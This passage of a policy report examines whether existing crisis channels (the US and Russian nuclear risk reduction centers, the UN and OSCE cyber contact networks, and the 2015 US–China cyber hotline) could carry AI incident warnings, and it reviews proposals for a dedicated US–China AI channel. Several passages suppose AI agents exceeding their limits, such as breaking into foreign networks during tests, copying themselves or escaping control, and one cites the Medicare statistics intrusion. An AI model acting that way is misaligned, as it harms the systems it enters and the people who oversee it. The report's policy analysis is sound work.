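| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty | tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons | 844 | 55 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | chemical weapons and inspections | 77 | 122 |
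| Hague Code of Conduct | missile and space launches | 66 | 114 |
| Two treaties on underground nuclear explosions | test sites and explosions | 8 | 8 |

These numbers show that the office is busy and practised, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov readily admit that the numbers don't show it has prevented a war.

### A duty to warn can exist without its own wire

In the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, Ruhl's model for an AI agreement, each side promised to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. Each also promised advance notice of missile launches that would leave its own territory in the other's direction. These promises took effect before the centers existed.

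In 1987, a protocol to the agreement that created the centers moved the launch notices promised in 1971 from the hotline to the centers, along with related launch notices from a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. The protocol did not include the accident warnings, which stayed on the hotline. The move did not change what the two sides owed each other.

The centers have also taken on new duties using the same communications link. In 1988 the two governments agreed to notify each other of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, because earlier agreements had covered only some launches, according to Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009). The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) requires each side to give the other at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise a year involving heavy bombers. Both kinds of notice go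 through the centers.

Washington and Beijing have promised a channel for AI incidents but have published no obligation to use it, so each government can choose whether to warn the other.

Goodwill messages, which the 1987 protocol allows but no treaty requires, do sometimes work. Washington sent one on 11 September 2001, when American forces were moving to a higher state of alert and the attack on the Pentagon had cut the normal military link with Moscow. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage had the center tell the Russians about the alert and add, "This is not directed at Russia." Hammer saw the message framed on the center's wall. A warning about a stray drone or a runaway AI agent could be just as short.

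Things went worse in January 1995, when Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket. They had told the Russian foreign ministry beforehand, but for reasons still unknown the notice never reached the defence ministry. Russian radar crews saw what looked like a missile, and President Boris Yeltsin put the country's strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice through the Russian center would have reached the right people. That is plausible because the center is inside the defence ministry, but it is hard to be sure without knowing how the original notice got lost.

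### Why the 2013 cyber package had three routes

In June 2013, Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin gave the centers a subject that nobody had planned for in 1987. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three ways for the two governments to communicate about cyber incidents:

- Their computer emergency response teams (CERTs), the technical bodies that handle cyber incidents, would exchange data on malware that seemed to come from the other country's territory.
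- The centers would carry formal inquiries about "cybersecurity incidents of national concern".
- A secure voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, in case they needed to manage a crisis directly.

Having three lines keeps different kinds of messages separate. Engineers may want a steady supply of malware signatures, which no diplomat needs to see. A formal inquiry asking another government whether it knows about an attack needs careful wording and a written record, but not a senior official on the telephone. If an attack had already blacked out a city, two people close to their presidents might need to talk at once. On a single line, inquiries could easily get lost among the technical data, or officials could mistake an ordinary inquiry for the start of a crisis.

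The package also required few new arrangements. The centers already had the equipment and night-shift staff, and the 1987 agreement allowed the parties to change the list of notices by mutual consent. The voice line would run within the existing hotline system. The two governments also set up a working group, which met in Washington that November, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*.

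The watch officers' job was to pass an inquiry to the other side's "competent authorities", in the White House's phrase, so they did not need to be experts in hacking. On the Russian side, the national coordination center for computer incidents was in charge of the line, according to a Russian official's article in The Jakarta Post (2019). The Moscow Times (2018) reported that the center belongs to the FSB, the security service. An American question about hacking would therefore go from diplomats to military officers and then to the FSB.

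### What Washington sent in October 2016

The American government first used the cyber line shortly before the 2016 presidential election. It had already complained to Russia through other channels about interference in the election. CIA director John Brennan raised it with the head of the FSB on 4 August, Obama confronted Putin at a summit in Hangzhou on 5 September, and national security adviser Susan Rice handed the Russian ambassador a written message for Putin on 7 October. The Senate Intelligence Committee lists these warnings in the third volume of its report on the interference.

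The message over the centers' link went out on 31 October, eight days before the vote. Its full text is still secret. According to the committee, it alluded to the scanning of state election systems and to the public statement of 7 October, in which American intelligence accused the Russian government of directing the theft of Democratic Party documents. The next passage is blacked out. An American official told NBC that the message applied international law, including the law of armed conflict, to cyberspace and added, "We will hold Russia to those standards," NBC Philadelphia reported. The columnist David Ignatius, quoted by VOA, wrote that the sender used a template for crisis communication.

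Accounts differ on how directly the message accused Moscow. McClure (2016), in *The U.S. Response to Russian Pre-Election Meddling*, wrote that it made no specific claim about who was responsible. Fox Business' *Russian official offers to unveil correspondence with US* quotes Nikolai Murashov, deputy head of the Russian computer-incident center, saying that the first request concerned the hacking of the Democratic National Committee, but the specialist blog post relays reports that it concerned only the election process. The committee's summary is consistent with both accounts, because the 7 October statement also covered the stolen documents.

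The committee knows of eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, and only three had any substance. The United States followed its first message with technical information about the malicious activity. Russia denied any connection to the activity and said it had been a victim of some of it. Murashov called the Russian reply an "exhaustive answer" and said his center had sent it before Donald Trump's inauguration. The reply could therefore have come almost 12 weeks after the first American message, well after the election that the message was about.

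Under the 1987 protocol, messages between the centers are confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. In 2018 Murashov offered to publish the correspondence if Washington consented. Washington refused, according to the Russian official in The Jakarta Post, so outsiders can't check how exhaustive the answer was.

American officials have given accounts of the message's purpose that are hard to reconcile. According to McClure, one told the press that using this channel "was part of the messaging", which suggests that the line was chosen to convey how serious the matter was. Rice told the Senate committee that using the line was not an escalation. She said it would answer Russian officials' frequent objection that Washington was not using standard, official channels, and that Obama had already delivered the real warning in Hangzhou.

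According to a passage quoted by emptywheel, a senior intelligence official told NBC that the message was "muddled", with no clear line or stated consequences, and that the Russian reply was non-committal. Rice thought the warnings as a whole had some effect, since Russia could have done more than it did, but conceded that nobody can be completely sure. Any effect is even harder to attribute to this one message, which followed several similar ones.

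The channel worked fairly well during the exchange. Messages arrived, a technical office answered them, and the two sides could pass data back and forth. Obama's warning was weak as a threat, but the blog post argues that the channel was never meant for threats. The 2013 package was supposed to help governments ask about intrusions they might otherwise mistake for an attack. The post says a telephone call between foreign ministers would have suited Obama's warning better, but acknowledges why officials wanted exact words in writing and why the leaders' hotline seemed too dramatic.

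An AI accident would be much closer to the centers' original purpose. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Russian ministry during a test, Washington could tell Moscow whose agent it was and that nobody had ordered the break-in. The centers' use in 2016 did not test this kind of message, because one government was accusing the other of acting deliberately.

The line has seen little use since. Daniel reports 26 cyber messages from 2017 to 2022, including those exchanged with European states, compared with nearly 13,000 messages under New START. Russia still seemed to value the arrangement. In 2020, Putin proposed keeping the cyber channels open through both the centers and the CERTs (*Statement by H.E. Mr. Vladimir Putin, President of the Russian Federation*).

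### What watch officers could do with an AI warning

Twenty-six messages would be too little work for a stand-alone office. Its staff would go weeks at a time with nothing to send, and might well mishandle the one message that mattered. At the centers, work on other treaties keeps the officers in practice. This is probably the best argument for giving AI incidents to an office that already has other work.

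The officers are generalists, mostly diplomats and civil servants, with technicians to run the equipment. They could handle the first message, which needs accurate translation and fast delivery, but they would need specialist help with follow-up questions, such as whether the agent could copy itself or which of its passwords still worked. The 2013 model sensibly has the center relay such questions to a specialist office, which answers them. For this to work with AI, that office has to exist and be as reliably available at all hours as the watch officers are.

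The two sides would also have to agree on a format. A missile notice is easy to standardise because both sides know what a missile is and the sender knows what it plans to launch. The sender of an AI notice might need to name the system and its operator, describe what the system is doing and what it can reach, and say whether anyone has stopped it. In the first hour, the sender may not know much of this. The form would have to allow blanks and a follow-up notice, and companies would have to let the government fill in the rest. Until the two sides agreed on a form, they could send plain text as a goodwill message, as Armitage did.

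The nuclear label could make a software fault look worse than it is. The official who said in 2016 that the choice of channel was part of the message was counting on such an effect. The American office was renamed the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in 2021 to reflect its work outside nuclear arms control. Regular routine messages probably do more than the new name to make a warning about AI seem ordinary.

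### Beijing has no known counterpart

For a US–China channel, most of these advantages are still hypothetical. Gottemoeller and Zhukov could not establish in 2023 whether China had an office comparable to the Russian center. The American center worked in six languages, not including Chinese, according to the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*. Hammer reported in 2023 that the center's staff were experimenting with machine translation in case they eventually needed more languages than they could cover around the clock.

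China has experience with formal notices. Under agreements of 1996 and 1997, it exchanges data with Russia and three Central Asian states about military forces near their shared borders, and accepts inspections. It also has an agreement with Russia on notifying missile launches. Some Chinese office must therefore know how to prepare a launch notice and send it to a foreign government on time.

It is harder to say whether that office could send Washington a notice without asking permission each time. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe a Chinese government that is not used to routine communication without constant supervision from above, which fits the record of the telephone lines. The centers' method might still suit Beijing better than a hotline, because the leadership would approve a format once, in calm conditions, and junior staff would then fill it in. China has also told other members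 of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty that preventing crises should come before controlling them, and formatted notices are a tool for prevention.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose that the five recognised nuclear powers brief each other on how existing notices work while they negotiate an agreement on launches. The five would build a common technical platform only once they were used to exchanging notices. An AI channel that had to wait for all of this would take years. Washington and Beijing could skip the nuclear steps and open a pair of similar offices for AI alone, as proposals for an "AI Risk Reduction Center" suggest, but they would then be creating a new channel modelled on the nuclear centers rather than using an existing one.

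Recent diplomacy has brought the launch agreement only slightly nearer. In August 2026 the United States, Ukraine and 39 other states called for advance notice of ballistic missile launches, Shulha reported in *США, Україна та ще 39 країн закликали заздалегідь інформувати про пуски*. In November, Trump, Putin and Xi agreed at Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), a Russian state media article. The article mentions neither notification centers nor launch notices.

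### What stopped with New START and what continued

A center that depends on arms control for its work could suffer when a treaty breaks down. Russia suspended New START in February 2023 and said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine. Until then, Russia had sent about 700 to 1,000 notices a year under the treaty, reporting such things as bomber movements and the destruction of old missiles, but it stopped sending them after the suspension. The United States kept sending its own until June, hoping to persuade Russia to return, and then stopped too. American officials told Hammer that total Russian traffic would probably fall below a tenth of its 2019 level.

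New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its central limits informally, but the United States did not respond, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). Six months later, Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the two countries still had no dialogue on arms control.

Yet some messages continued after the treaty ended. When the 41 states made their appeal in August, the Russian foreign ministry replied that it was not meant for Russia, which already exchanges launch notices with the United States. RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) carried the statement, and Vedomosti's *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) also reported that Russia did not consider the appeal addressed to it. This is Russia's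 own account, but it seems unlikely to be invented, since the United States would know at once whether it was true.

| Type of message | Where it comes from | What happened to it | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on nuclear forces | New START, 2010 | Russia stopped in early 2023, the United States in June 2023 | Treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Missile launch notices | Launch agreement of 1988 | Continued | Russian foreign ministry, August 2026 |
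| Line tests and maintenance messages | 1987 agreement on the centers | Continued | American officials, late 2023 |
| Cyber incident notices | 2013 package and European agreements | Still among the American center's subjects, though Russia's part is unclear | Gamberini (2024), in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)* |

The launch notices are covered by a separate agreement, so Russia could suspend New START without ending them. A duty to report AI incidents should also have its own agreement, because a duty written into an arms treaty could be suspended or end with it. The American center would also benefit from a firmer legal basis, since it exists by presidential decision. A bill in Congress, H.R. 8086, would establish it by law, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress Docket's summary, *To establish a National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*,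 says the bill would also require the center to operate around the clock.

Separate agreements may not be the whole explanation. A launch notice also protects the sender, who doesn't want anyone to mistake a test for an attack. An update on nuclear forces mainly helps the other side, so withholding it is a convenient way to apply pressure. A warning that one's own AI system has gone wrong would also protect the sender, so Moscow or Beijing might keep sending such warnings during a serious dispute. The announcements Ruhl suggested, of big training runs and new AI-enabled weapons, look more like New START data and would probably stop first.

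## Could the contact networks for cyber incidents carry warnings about AI?

Governments already keep lists of offices to contact when something goes wrong on a computer network. These lists would probably work well for one kind of AI incident, an AI agent that gets into someone else's systems, because the victim's technicians would treat it as an intrusion. They are a poor fit for a stolen model, a biological danger or anything that a general has to decide. Washington and Beijing have also tried a separate hotline for cyber incidents. They agreed on it in 2015 and opened it in 2016, but the public record of it ends in October 2017.

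### Two contacts per country in the UN directory

Dominioni (2026), in *Confidence-building measures*, traces the UN directory back to 2013, when a group of government experts first mentioned national contacts for cyber crises. In 2022 member states agreed to create a worldwide list, and the UN opened it on 9 May 2024 with entries from 92 states. By July 2026 the number had risen to 125, about two-thirds of the UN's members. That figure comes from Russia's delegate, in an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. The Global Mechanism, the permanent UN forum on cyber security, took over the directory in 2026.

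The UN asks each state for a diplomatic contact and a technical one. Germany, for example, lists its Federal Foreign Office and its cybersecurity agency. A request goes roughly like this:

1. The sender looks up the other state's entry and chooses the diplomatic or the technical contact.
2. The sender writes to that contact directly.
3. The contact confirms receipt and finds the authority that can deal with the matter.
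4. That authority investigates and replies, if it wants to. Using the directory is voluntary at every stage.

Germany has described a request that stalled at the third step. Its delegate said in July 2026 that "a certain state" had repeatedly sent the German cybersecurity agency the same message, even after the agency confirmed receipt and suggested bringing in a second authority. Russia's delegate complained in the same debate that certain capitals "simply ignore our requests for political reasons", especially capitals that accuse other states of cyberattacks. Neither delegate named the other's country, so they may have been describing different exchanges, but two governments could easily give these two accounts of the same one.

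Repeated messages burden small countries more than large ones. Kiribati's delegate said that every message draws on the same small team that defends the country's networks, according to the United Nations transcript of the previous day. In Nauru, the same people are often in charge of cyber security, diplomacy and digital policy.

The UN's disarmament office tests the directory by sending each contact a "ping", an email to be acknowledged within 24 hours. It sent the first one in June 2024. The results don't seem to be widely shared, since Russia wants the office to tell states about them and the Dominican Republic wants it to share the response figures. Russia's delegate also said the directory contains "dead contacts", people with no authority to work on incidents, and technical contacts who can't be reached at night. Russia proposed the directory and is proud of it, so it had little reason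 to exaggerate the faults.

A one-day deadline is reasonable for checking that an email address works, but far too long if an AI agent is still moving through a hospital's computers. The UN has also rehearsed more realistic cases. Its disarmament office, its disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the International Telecommunication Union ran a first simulation exercise in March 2025, and Canada backed a second for the autumn of 2026.

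Delegates discussed AI at the July session, mostly as a source of new threats. Ghana listed it among new security challenges, according to another United Nations transcript. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked whether existing law protects people well enough from increasingly autonomous cyber capabilities. But when delegates discussed the directory on 23 July, none proposed using it for AI incidents. The subject could still come up in one of the forum's working groups, which covers emerging threats and the effects of new technology, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026).

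### Six minutes or fourteen hours

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has an older network with better-documented response times. The OSCE's 57 members include the United States and Russia, but not China. Under the eighth of its 16 measures for building confidence in cyberspace, each state nominates a contact point, and in practice the network has both policy and technical contacts. The OSCE text also encourages a fast channel "at policy levels of authority", which the UN directory lacks, so that one state can raise a concern with another as a matter of national security.

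A policy official who wants to ask about an attack can write to a counterpart through the OSCE's system, and the counterpart takes the question to technicians in their own country. The OSCE's *Communications Network* describes about 150 secure terminals in almost all the members' capitals. The Netherlands set up the system in 1992, and states now use it for cyber notifications as well as their older commitments.

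In 2016 the OSCE tested how quickly the contacts would answer. It reported that 48 states responded, the fastest in six minutes. Their median response time was 14 hours and 11 minutes, a delay that could easily occur if an official had gone home for the night. The count does not include the other nine members.

This was a single test ten years ago, and the network may have become faster since. Its contacts now meet once a year, and people who have met are more likely to pick up the phone. But attendance has dropped. The OSCE counted 86 contacts from 51 states at the fourth annual meeting, 69 experts from 41 states at the fifth in June 2025, and 63 representatives of 41 states in June 2026. Its account of the 2026 meeting mentions "rapid technological change" but not AI.

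UNIDIR (2023) surveyed regional contact networks and found that only a few secretariats ran pings to test them. By comparison, the American and Russian nuclear centers check their link every two hours. UNIDIR also recommended that secretariats ask states for updated contact details on a schedule.

### What technicians tell each other

Technicians at national CERTs do much of the practical work with each other, usually without diplomats. Suppose a hospital notices that someone has logged in from abroad and is copying files. The national CERT collects the times, the network addresses and any hostile software, and sends them to the CERT of the country where the traffic seems to come from. That team finds the company that owns the address and asks it to disconnect the machine. Meanwhile, the first team sends the same technical traces, known as indicators of compromise, to other organisations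 so they can check their own systems for them.

CERTs can respond to an incident without settling who was to blame. An engineer can block an address and reset passwords before anyone knows whether the intruder was a teenager, a spy or a faulty program. This is probably their greatest advantage for AI incidents, because in the first hours the victim will often not know that an AI system was involved.

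These relationships are mostly between people who already know each other. When hackers attacked Tonga's health system in 2025, existing partners sent help quickly, and Tonga later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming those responsible. Canada helped coordinate information with the American and Mexican CERTs for the 2026 football World Cup. The Dominican Republic's delegate concluded from a ransomware crisis in Latin America a few years ago that direct technical cooperation between countries was what mattered, and that diplomatic confidence-building measures are not necessarily tools for responding in real time.

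The European Union and Germany both want states to use the UN directory where they have no other contact, and to keep using their CERT links where those work. If states do this, an AI warning from Berlin to Paris would hardly ever go through the directory, but one from Berlin to a Pacific island might.

### The hotline that faded away

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced a cyber agreement on 25 September 2015, during Xi's visit to Washington. According to the White House text, reprinted in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015), each side promised to answer the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity coming from its own territory. Ministers would meet twice a year to review the answers, and would have a hotline "for the escalation of issues" that came up while officials were handling a request.

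The hotline was therefore meant for following up on stalled requests more than for raising alarms. Attorney General Lynch and Secretary of Homeland Security Johnson led the dialogue for the United States. They described it as a way to make sure that both governments kept their promises, including a promise not to steal companies' secrets for commercial gain. Guo Shengkun, the minister of public security, who ran the police, led for China.

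The hotline took more than 14 months to open. In December 2015 the ministers agreed on guidelines for what a request should contain and how fast an answer should come, but put off deciding the hotline's scope and procedures, according to the US Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). The two sides held a tabletop exercise the following April. The US Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016) reported that by June they had a work plan and intended to test the hotline before September. The ministers welcomed its launch in December 2016. At the same pace, the AI channel would open around the end of 2027.

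Nobody has publicly documented a call about an actual incident. The US Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) reports that the two sides decided to "continue to use the hotline", so someone had presumably used it by then, if only for the test. China Daily's *China, US improve cooperation in cybersecurity* (2016), citing the Chinese delegation, describes an agreement to improve the hotline, which also suggests it was already running. The governments also planned to exchange malicious network addresses and malware samples regularly. This might have kept their technicians in practice, as treaty notices do for the nuclear centers, but it is unclear whether the exchanges ever began.

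Donald Trump and Xi replaced the dialogue with a new one in 2017. When it met on 4 October that year, both sides said that the documents they had agreed since 2015 remained valid, according to Federal Times' *Trump admin, China reaffirm commitment to 2015 cyber agreement* (2017). Digital Watch's *First US-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue takes place* reported that they also promised to make full use of the hotline for urgent problems in significant cyber incidents. That is the last known official mention of the hotline. Neither government announced that it had closed, and it most likely fell out of use as the meetings tapered off. In 2015 the ministers had planned to meet twice a year, but by the end of 2016 they had cut that to once.

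The hotline's purpose was also narrow. Herb Lin, a cyber policy scholar quoted by emptywheel, noted at the outset that it seemed to apply to cybercrime "and not to cyber issues related to national security". CyberScoop's *U.S. moves ahead on anti-cybercrime cooperation with Chinese* confirms that the arrangement excluded national security espionage, such as the huge theft of personnel records from the US government. American officers wanted to talk to the PLA about cyber matters. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*, the Chinese side answered that making "full use" of existing platforms would be more fruitful. The article attributes this reluctance to anger over the American indictment of five PLA hackers.

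The US–China line announced in 2015 is the closest there has been to a trial of a separate line between the two countries for one new technology problem, and the result is discouraging. The two governments sensibly named the lead ministries, agreed on what a request should contain, held an exercise and planned a test, but the line still left almost no trace. The 2026 announcement had less detail than the 2015 one, and it again tied a channel to a dialogue that could stop meeting.

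The 2015 hotline is an imperfect comparison because a government using it would usually have been complaining about hackers in the other country, which gave the other side a strong reason to stall. If Bessent's description of the AI channel holds, a government would use it to report trouble with its own models. Beijing would have less reason to refuse an American call about an American model, though Washington would also find that call harder to make because it would be admitting a problem of its own.

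### An intrusion with no intruder

Whether a cyber network can carry an AI warning depends largely on whether the incident leaves traces that a CERT would notice.

| AI incident | What a CERT would see | How much the cyber networks could do |
|---|---|---|
| A company's AI agent enters a foreign ministry's network during a test | Logins and traffic from the company's addresses | Most of what is needed: find the operator, have the agent stopped, change the passwords |
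| A thief copies a model's weights | A break-in and a large outgoing transfer, if anyone spots them | Investigate the break-in, but not get the copy back or judge how dangerous it is |
| A model helps someone plan a biological attack | Probably nothing | Very little, since health agencies and police would have to act |
| An armed drone's software fails | Probably nothing | Almost nothing, since CERTs command no forces |

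The contact networks for cyber incidents are best suited to warnings about a runaway AI agent. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics service in June 2026 had all the usual features of a cyber incident, and a foreign CERT could handle a similar one by asking an American team to find the operator. The victim could also raise the warning, which matters if the company hasn't noticed what its agent has done.

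Some of the CERTs' usual methods would work less well against AI agents. Technicians recognise malware partly by its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, and can search for that code on thousands of machines. An AI agent can write new tools for each victim or use the ones already installed there, so a fingerprint from one network may match nothing on the next. Records from the company that runs the model would be more useful, because they show which model the agent used, whose account it was running on and what task someone had given it.

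When states discussed dedicated contacts for the private sector at the UN, several were cautious, including China and the United States, according to Dominioni. Without a direct contact at the company, a warning about AI would have to go from the victim to its national CERT, then to the American or Chinese contact, and then to the company. Any reply would have to return the same way.

Intent is also harder to judge when an AI agent causes the incident. The British delegate said in July that a state might use the directory or its CERT contacts to deal with malicious activity from abroad, but might choose not to use the directory if the activity was clearly part of another state's deliberate campaign. An AI agent that exceeds its limits fits neither description well, because nobody meant any harm but the result can look exactly like a campaign to the victim. The 2015 US–China text had the same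 gap because it covered "malicious cyber activity", which excludes accidents.

The theft of a model's weights fits the cyber contact networks better, at least at first. Breaking into a laboratory to copy a model is ordinary hacking, and the ministers' 2015 list of crimes to work on together included the theft of trade secrets. But the thief can then run the copy on other machines, where it leaves nothing for the laboratory's technicians to trace. Other governments will mainly want to know what the model can do. A CERT is unlikely to know that, and the laboratory may not want to tell a foreign government.

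### Is one more field on the form enough?

The easiest change would be to add an AI entry to the standard message for cyber contacts. The UN hasn't agreed on that message yet, so this is a convenient time to add one. Its disarmament office circulated an example in March 2025, and states left the final version to the Global Mechanism. Thailand has suggested adding entries for urgency and confidentiality. Russia thinks the draft is adequate for diplomats but wants precise technical data in messages between technicians, while Singapore would rather let states use the directory flexibly before writing more templates. No delegation asked for an AI entry in the July debate on the directory, though it would be no more unusual than the entries Thailand suggested.

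The entry should be very simple, such as "AI system involved: yes, no or unknown" followed by a space for free text. That would be enough to make a duty officer look for someone who understands models, and it would avoid a dispute over definitions. States are unlikely to agree soon on when a model has "escaped", given that they can't agree on what cyber terms mean. Several states have proposed a shared glossary of cyber terms at the UN, but others opposed it as slow and likely to fail. Iran tried again in July 2026 with a plan for a consolidated list of terms. The OSCE settled for asking each state to explain its own terms, with a common glossary as a longer-term goal.

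A short list of categories might come later, and industry has a possible starting point. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, sorts the information its members share into three kinds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026):

- weaknesses that someone could exploit in a model, such as tricks for getting round its safeguards
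- threats from people trying to gain access to a model or tamper with it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example with biological weapons or advanced hacking

Of the three categories on the list, weaknesses and threats resemble things that CERTs already exchange, but dangerous capabilities do not, because they concern what a model could do and there may be no incident to respond to. None of the three plainly covers a model that breaks into a computer by itself, which is where a CERT would be most useful. The list was made for sharing knowledge among developers, and it would need a fourth category to cover this case before governments could use it for warnings.

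A severity scale might help more than any definition. The Dominican Republic's delegate praised a common scale that lets states in the region see how serious another member's incident is and decide how much help to offer. A government can report that a hospital has lost its patient records, or that the damage is still spreading, without first working out whether an AI system was the cause.

Confidentiality also matters, because anyone who obtains a warning that explains how to remove a widely used model's safeguards can follow the explanation. Cyber teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colours that show how far a recipient may pass information on. Malaysia raised it at the UN as a possible shared standard. It would suit AI warnings without much change, at least between governments that trust each other to respect the colours.

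Even a good form would leave the largest gaps. Someone would still have to tell the technical contact which AI specialist to call and whether the contact may confirm that a model belongs to a domestic company. A diplomatic contact could reach the foreign ministry, but most of the listed offices couldn't promise that an army would hold its fire. No state would have to send the form. Germany's delegate said that confidence-building measures should avoid "expectations, or even obligations", and many governments value the directory because it commits them to so little.

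Vanuatu's delegate said the country already has to work with the UN directory, a round-the-clock network under the UN cybercrime convention, CERT contacts and regional arrangements, "often through the same handful of officials". An extra line for AI on a form these officials already use would add almost no work, while a separate AI contact would give them another channel to answer.

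## What would a separate AI channel add, and what would it duplicate?

A separate AI channel would mainly add people who understand AI. On the telephone lines and at the nuclear centers, whoever receives a warning has to find an expert, and most of the cyber contacts would have to do the same. A new channel could have experts at both ends from the start. Its supporters also expect it to be faster, better organized and harder to switch off during a dispute. But the two governments could make an existing line faster and better organized, and there is little evidence that a new line would survive a dispute better.

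### The case for a new line

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Karson Elmgren and Koh made the fullest case for a separate AI channel in provisional recommendations. Both work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Elmgren also co-wrote, with Sarah Godek, the proposal for an AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, so these two plans for a US–China channel are not independent.

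Karson and Koh find four gaps in the existing links:

- Speed. An AI incident may not leave time for diplomatic cables or for a telephone line that works by appointment.
- Expertise. Someone at each end has to judge how serious the incident is.
- Protocols. The two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for AI to fall back on.
- Resilience. China has left calls unanswered when relations were bad.

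Of the existing lines' weaknesses, only their lack of AI expertise clearly calls for a new channel. People on those lines would have to relay technical questions to specialists, and finding out whether a runaway agent can copy itself could take several rounds of questions. The governments could waive the appointment rule on the existing lines without creating a new one. A new channel would also start without definitions, and its resilience would still depend on whether Beijing wants to answer.

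The channel that Karson and Koh propose would link only the United States and China, because those two lead in AI and fewer parties would mean fewer competing agendas. Civilian agencies would run it. Neither government would have to send anything. Staff would exchange routine messages between emergencies to keep in practice. The two governments would formally recognise the channel and include provisions for renewing it. They could widen its scope or admit other countries later.

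Karson and Koh set a high threshold, requiring that an incident endanger human life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics service would probably not have met it, since OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patients' records. A high threshold prevents false alarms, but it also means staff would hardly ever handle a real alarm.

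Karson and Koh's plan has three tiers that set when and how officials use the channel. It borrows from the Frontier Model Forum, which has three categories: information sharing, a continuous exchange meant to prevent harm; incident reporting, a formal notice to a government body that a particular event has happened; and incident response. The tiers probably follow a similar order, starting with routine exchange. Karson and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because companies report to regulators, and the channel is supposed to be voluntary.

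After the September agreement, IAPS published a memo on how to get the channel working quickly. It recommends a standard text template for serious incidents, which would make the channel more like the nuclear centers than a telephone line.

### Keeping accusations off the line

Karson and Koh would use the channel for dangers that both governments share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and theft by a third party. They would exclude incidents that are "clearly adversarial" and that one government attributes to another. Officials would not use the channel to trade intelligence or argue over who was behind an attack.

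The history of the cyber links supports this rule. Washington wanted them largely for complaints, which gave Moscow and Beijing reasons to stall. A Chinese official can answer more easily if the message doesn't accuse China of anything.

The rule is hardest to apply in the first hours of an incident. In September 2026, US and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a military cyber operation. Washington or Beijing could then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). To the victim, the incident would look like an event that the rule excludes. Only the government responsible for the system could say that nobody had ordered the attack, so it would have to speak first.

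The victim would also have to decide whether to believe a message calling the attack an accident, since a government that had ordered the attack could use the channel to send the same message. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the September arrangement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less secretive with each other. The arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification. Logs from the company that runs the model would make lying harder, but they could also reveal how the model works.

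Another problem arises if investigators change their minds. Suppose Beijing uses the AI line to ask about an agent inside a Chinese power company, and then concludes that an American intelligence agency sent it. Under the rule, the discussion has to move elsewhere. Washington would learn from the move what Beijing had concluded, perhaps before Beijing was ready to say so.

### A dialogue that uses old and new channels

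Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with a notification procedure inside it. The dialogue would have four functions:

1. Develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
2. Exchange information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules.
3. Establish procedures for notifying each other of an incident.
4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

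Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group, as in the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the large annual talks that the two countries held from 2009 to 2016. The group would oversee several subgroups on military and non-military matters, which would include technical officials, cyber specialists and people from industry. The two governments would set up this structure in phases.

This combines both options, because drones, ships and aircraft would stay with the existing defence channels, while the new subgroups would take most of the rest, presumably including an uncontrolled AI agent in a military computer network. At least one of the existing channels is in regular use. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks held their 19th annual round in Washington in December 2025, according to the Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*.

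The main advantage of a separate AI channel is that the two governments would have to agree on definitions only once. A naval officer and a technology regulator could then mean the same thing by "loss of control". The channel would duplicate some work, since officials would discuss military AI in two sets of meetings, but different experts would attend each.

Industry's role in the subgroups may be harder to negotiate. An engineer from the company concerned could answer questions that officials cannot. But both governments were cautious about private-sector contacts at the UN, and a company may not want to describe its model's weaknesses in front of a foreign government.

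### Other proposals in Washington and Beijing

On 7 October 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called for a secure line to China modelled on the Washington–Moscow hotline. The governments had announced their channel less than two weeks earlier. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) reports that her proposed line would handle major malfunctions, loss of control over an autonomous system and other serious incidents that threaten either country's security.

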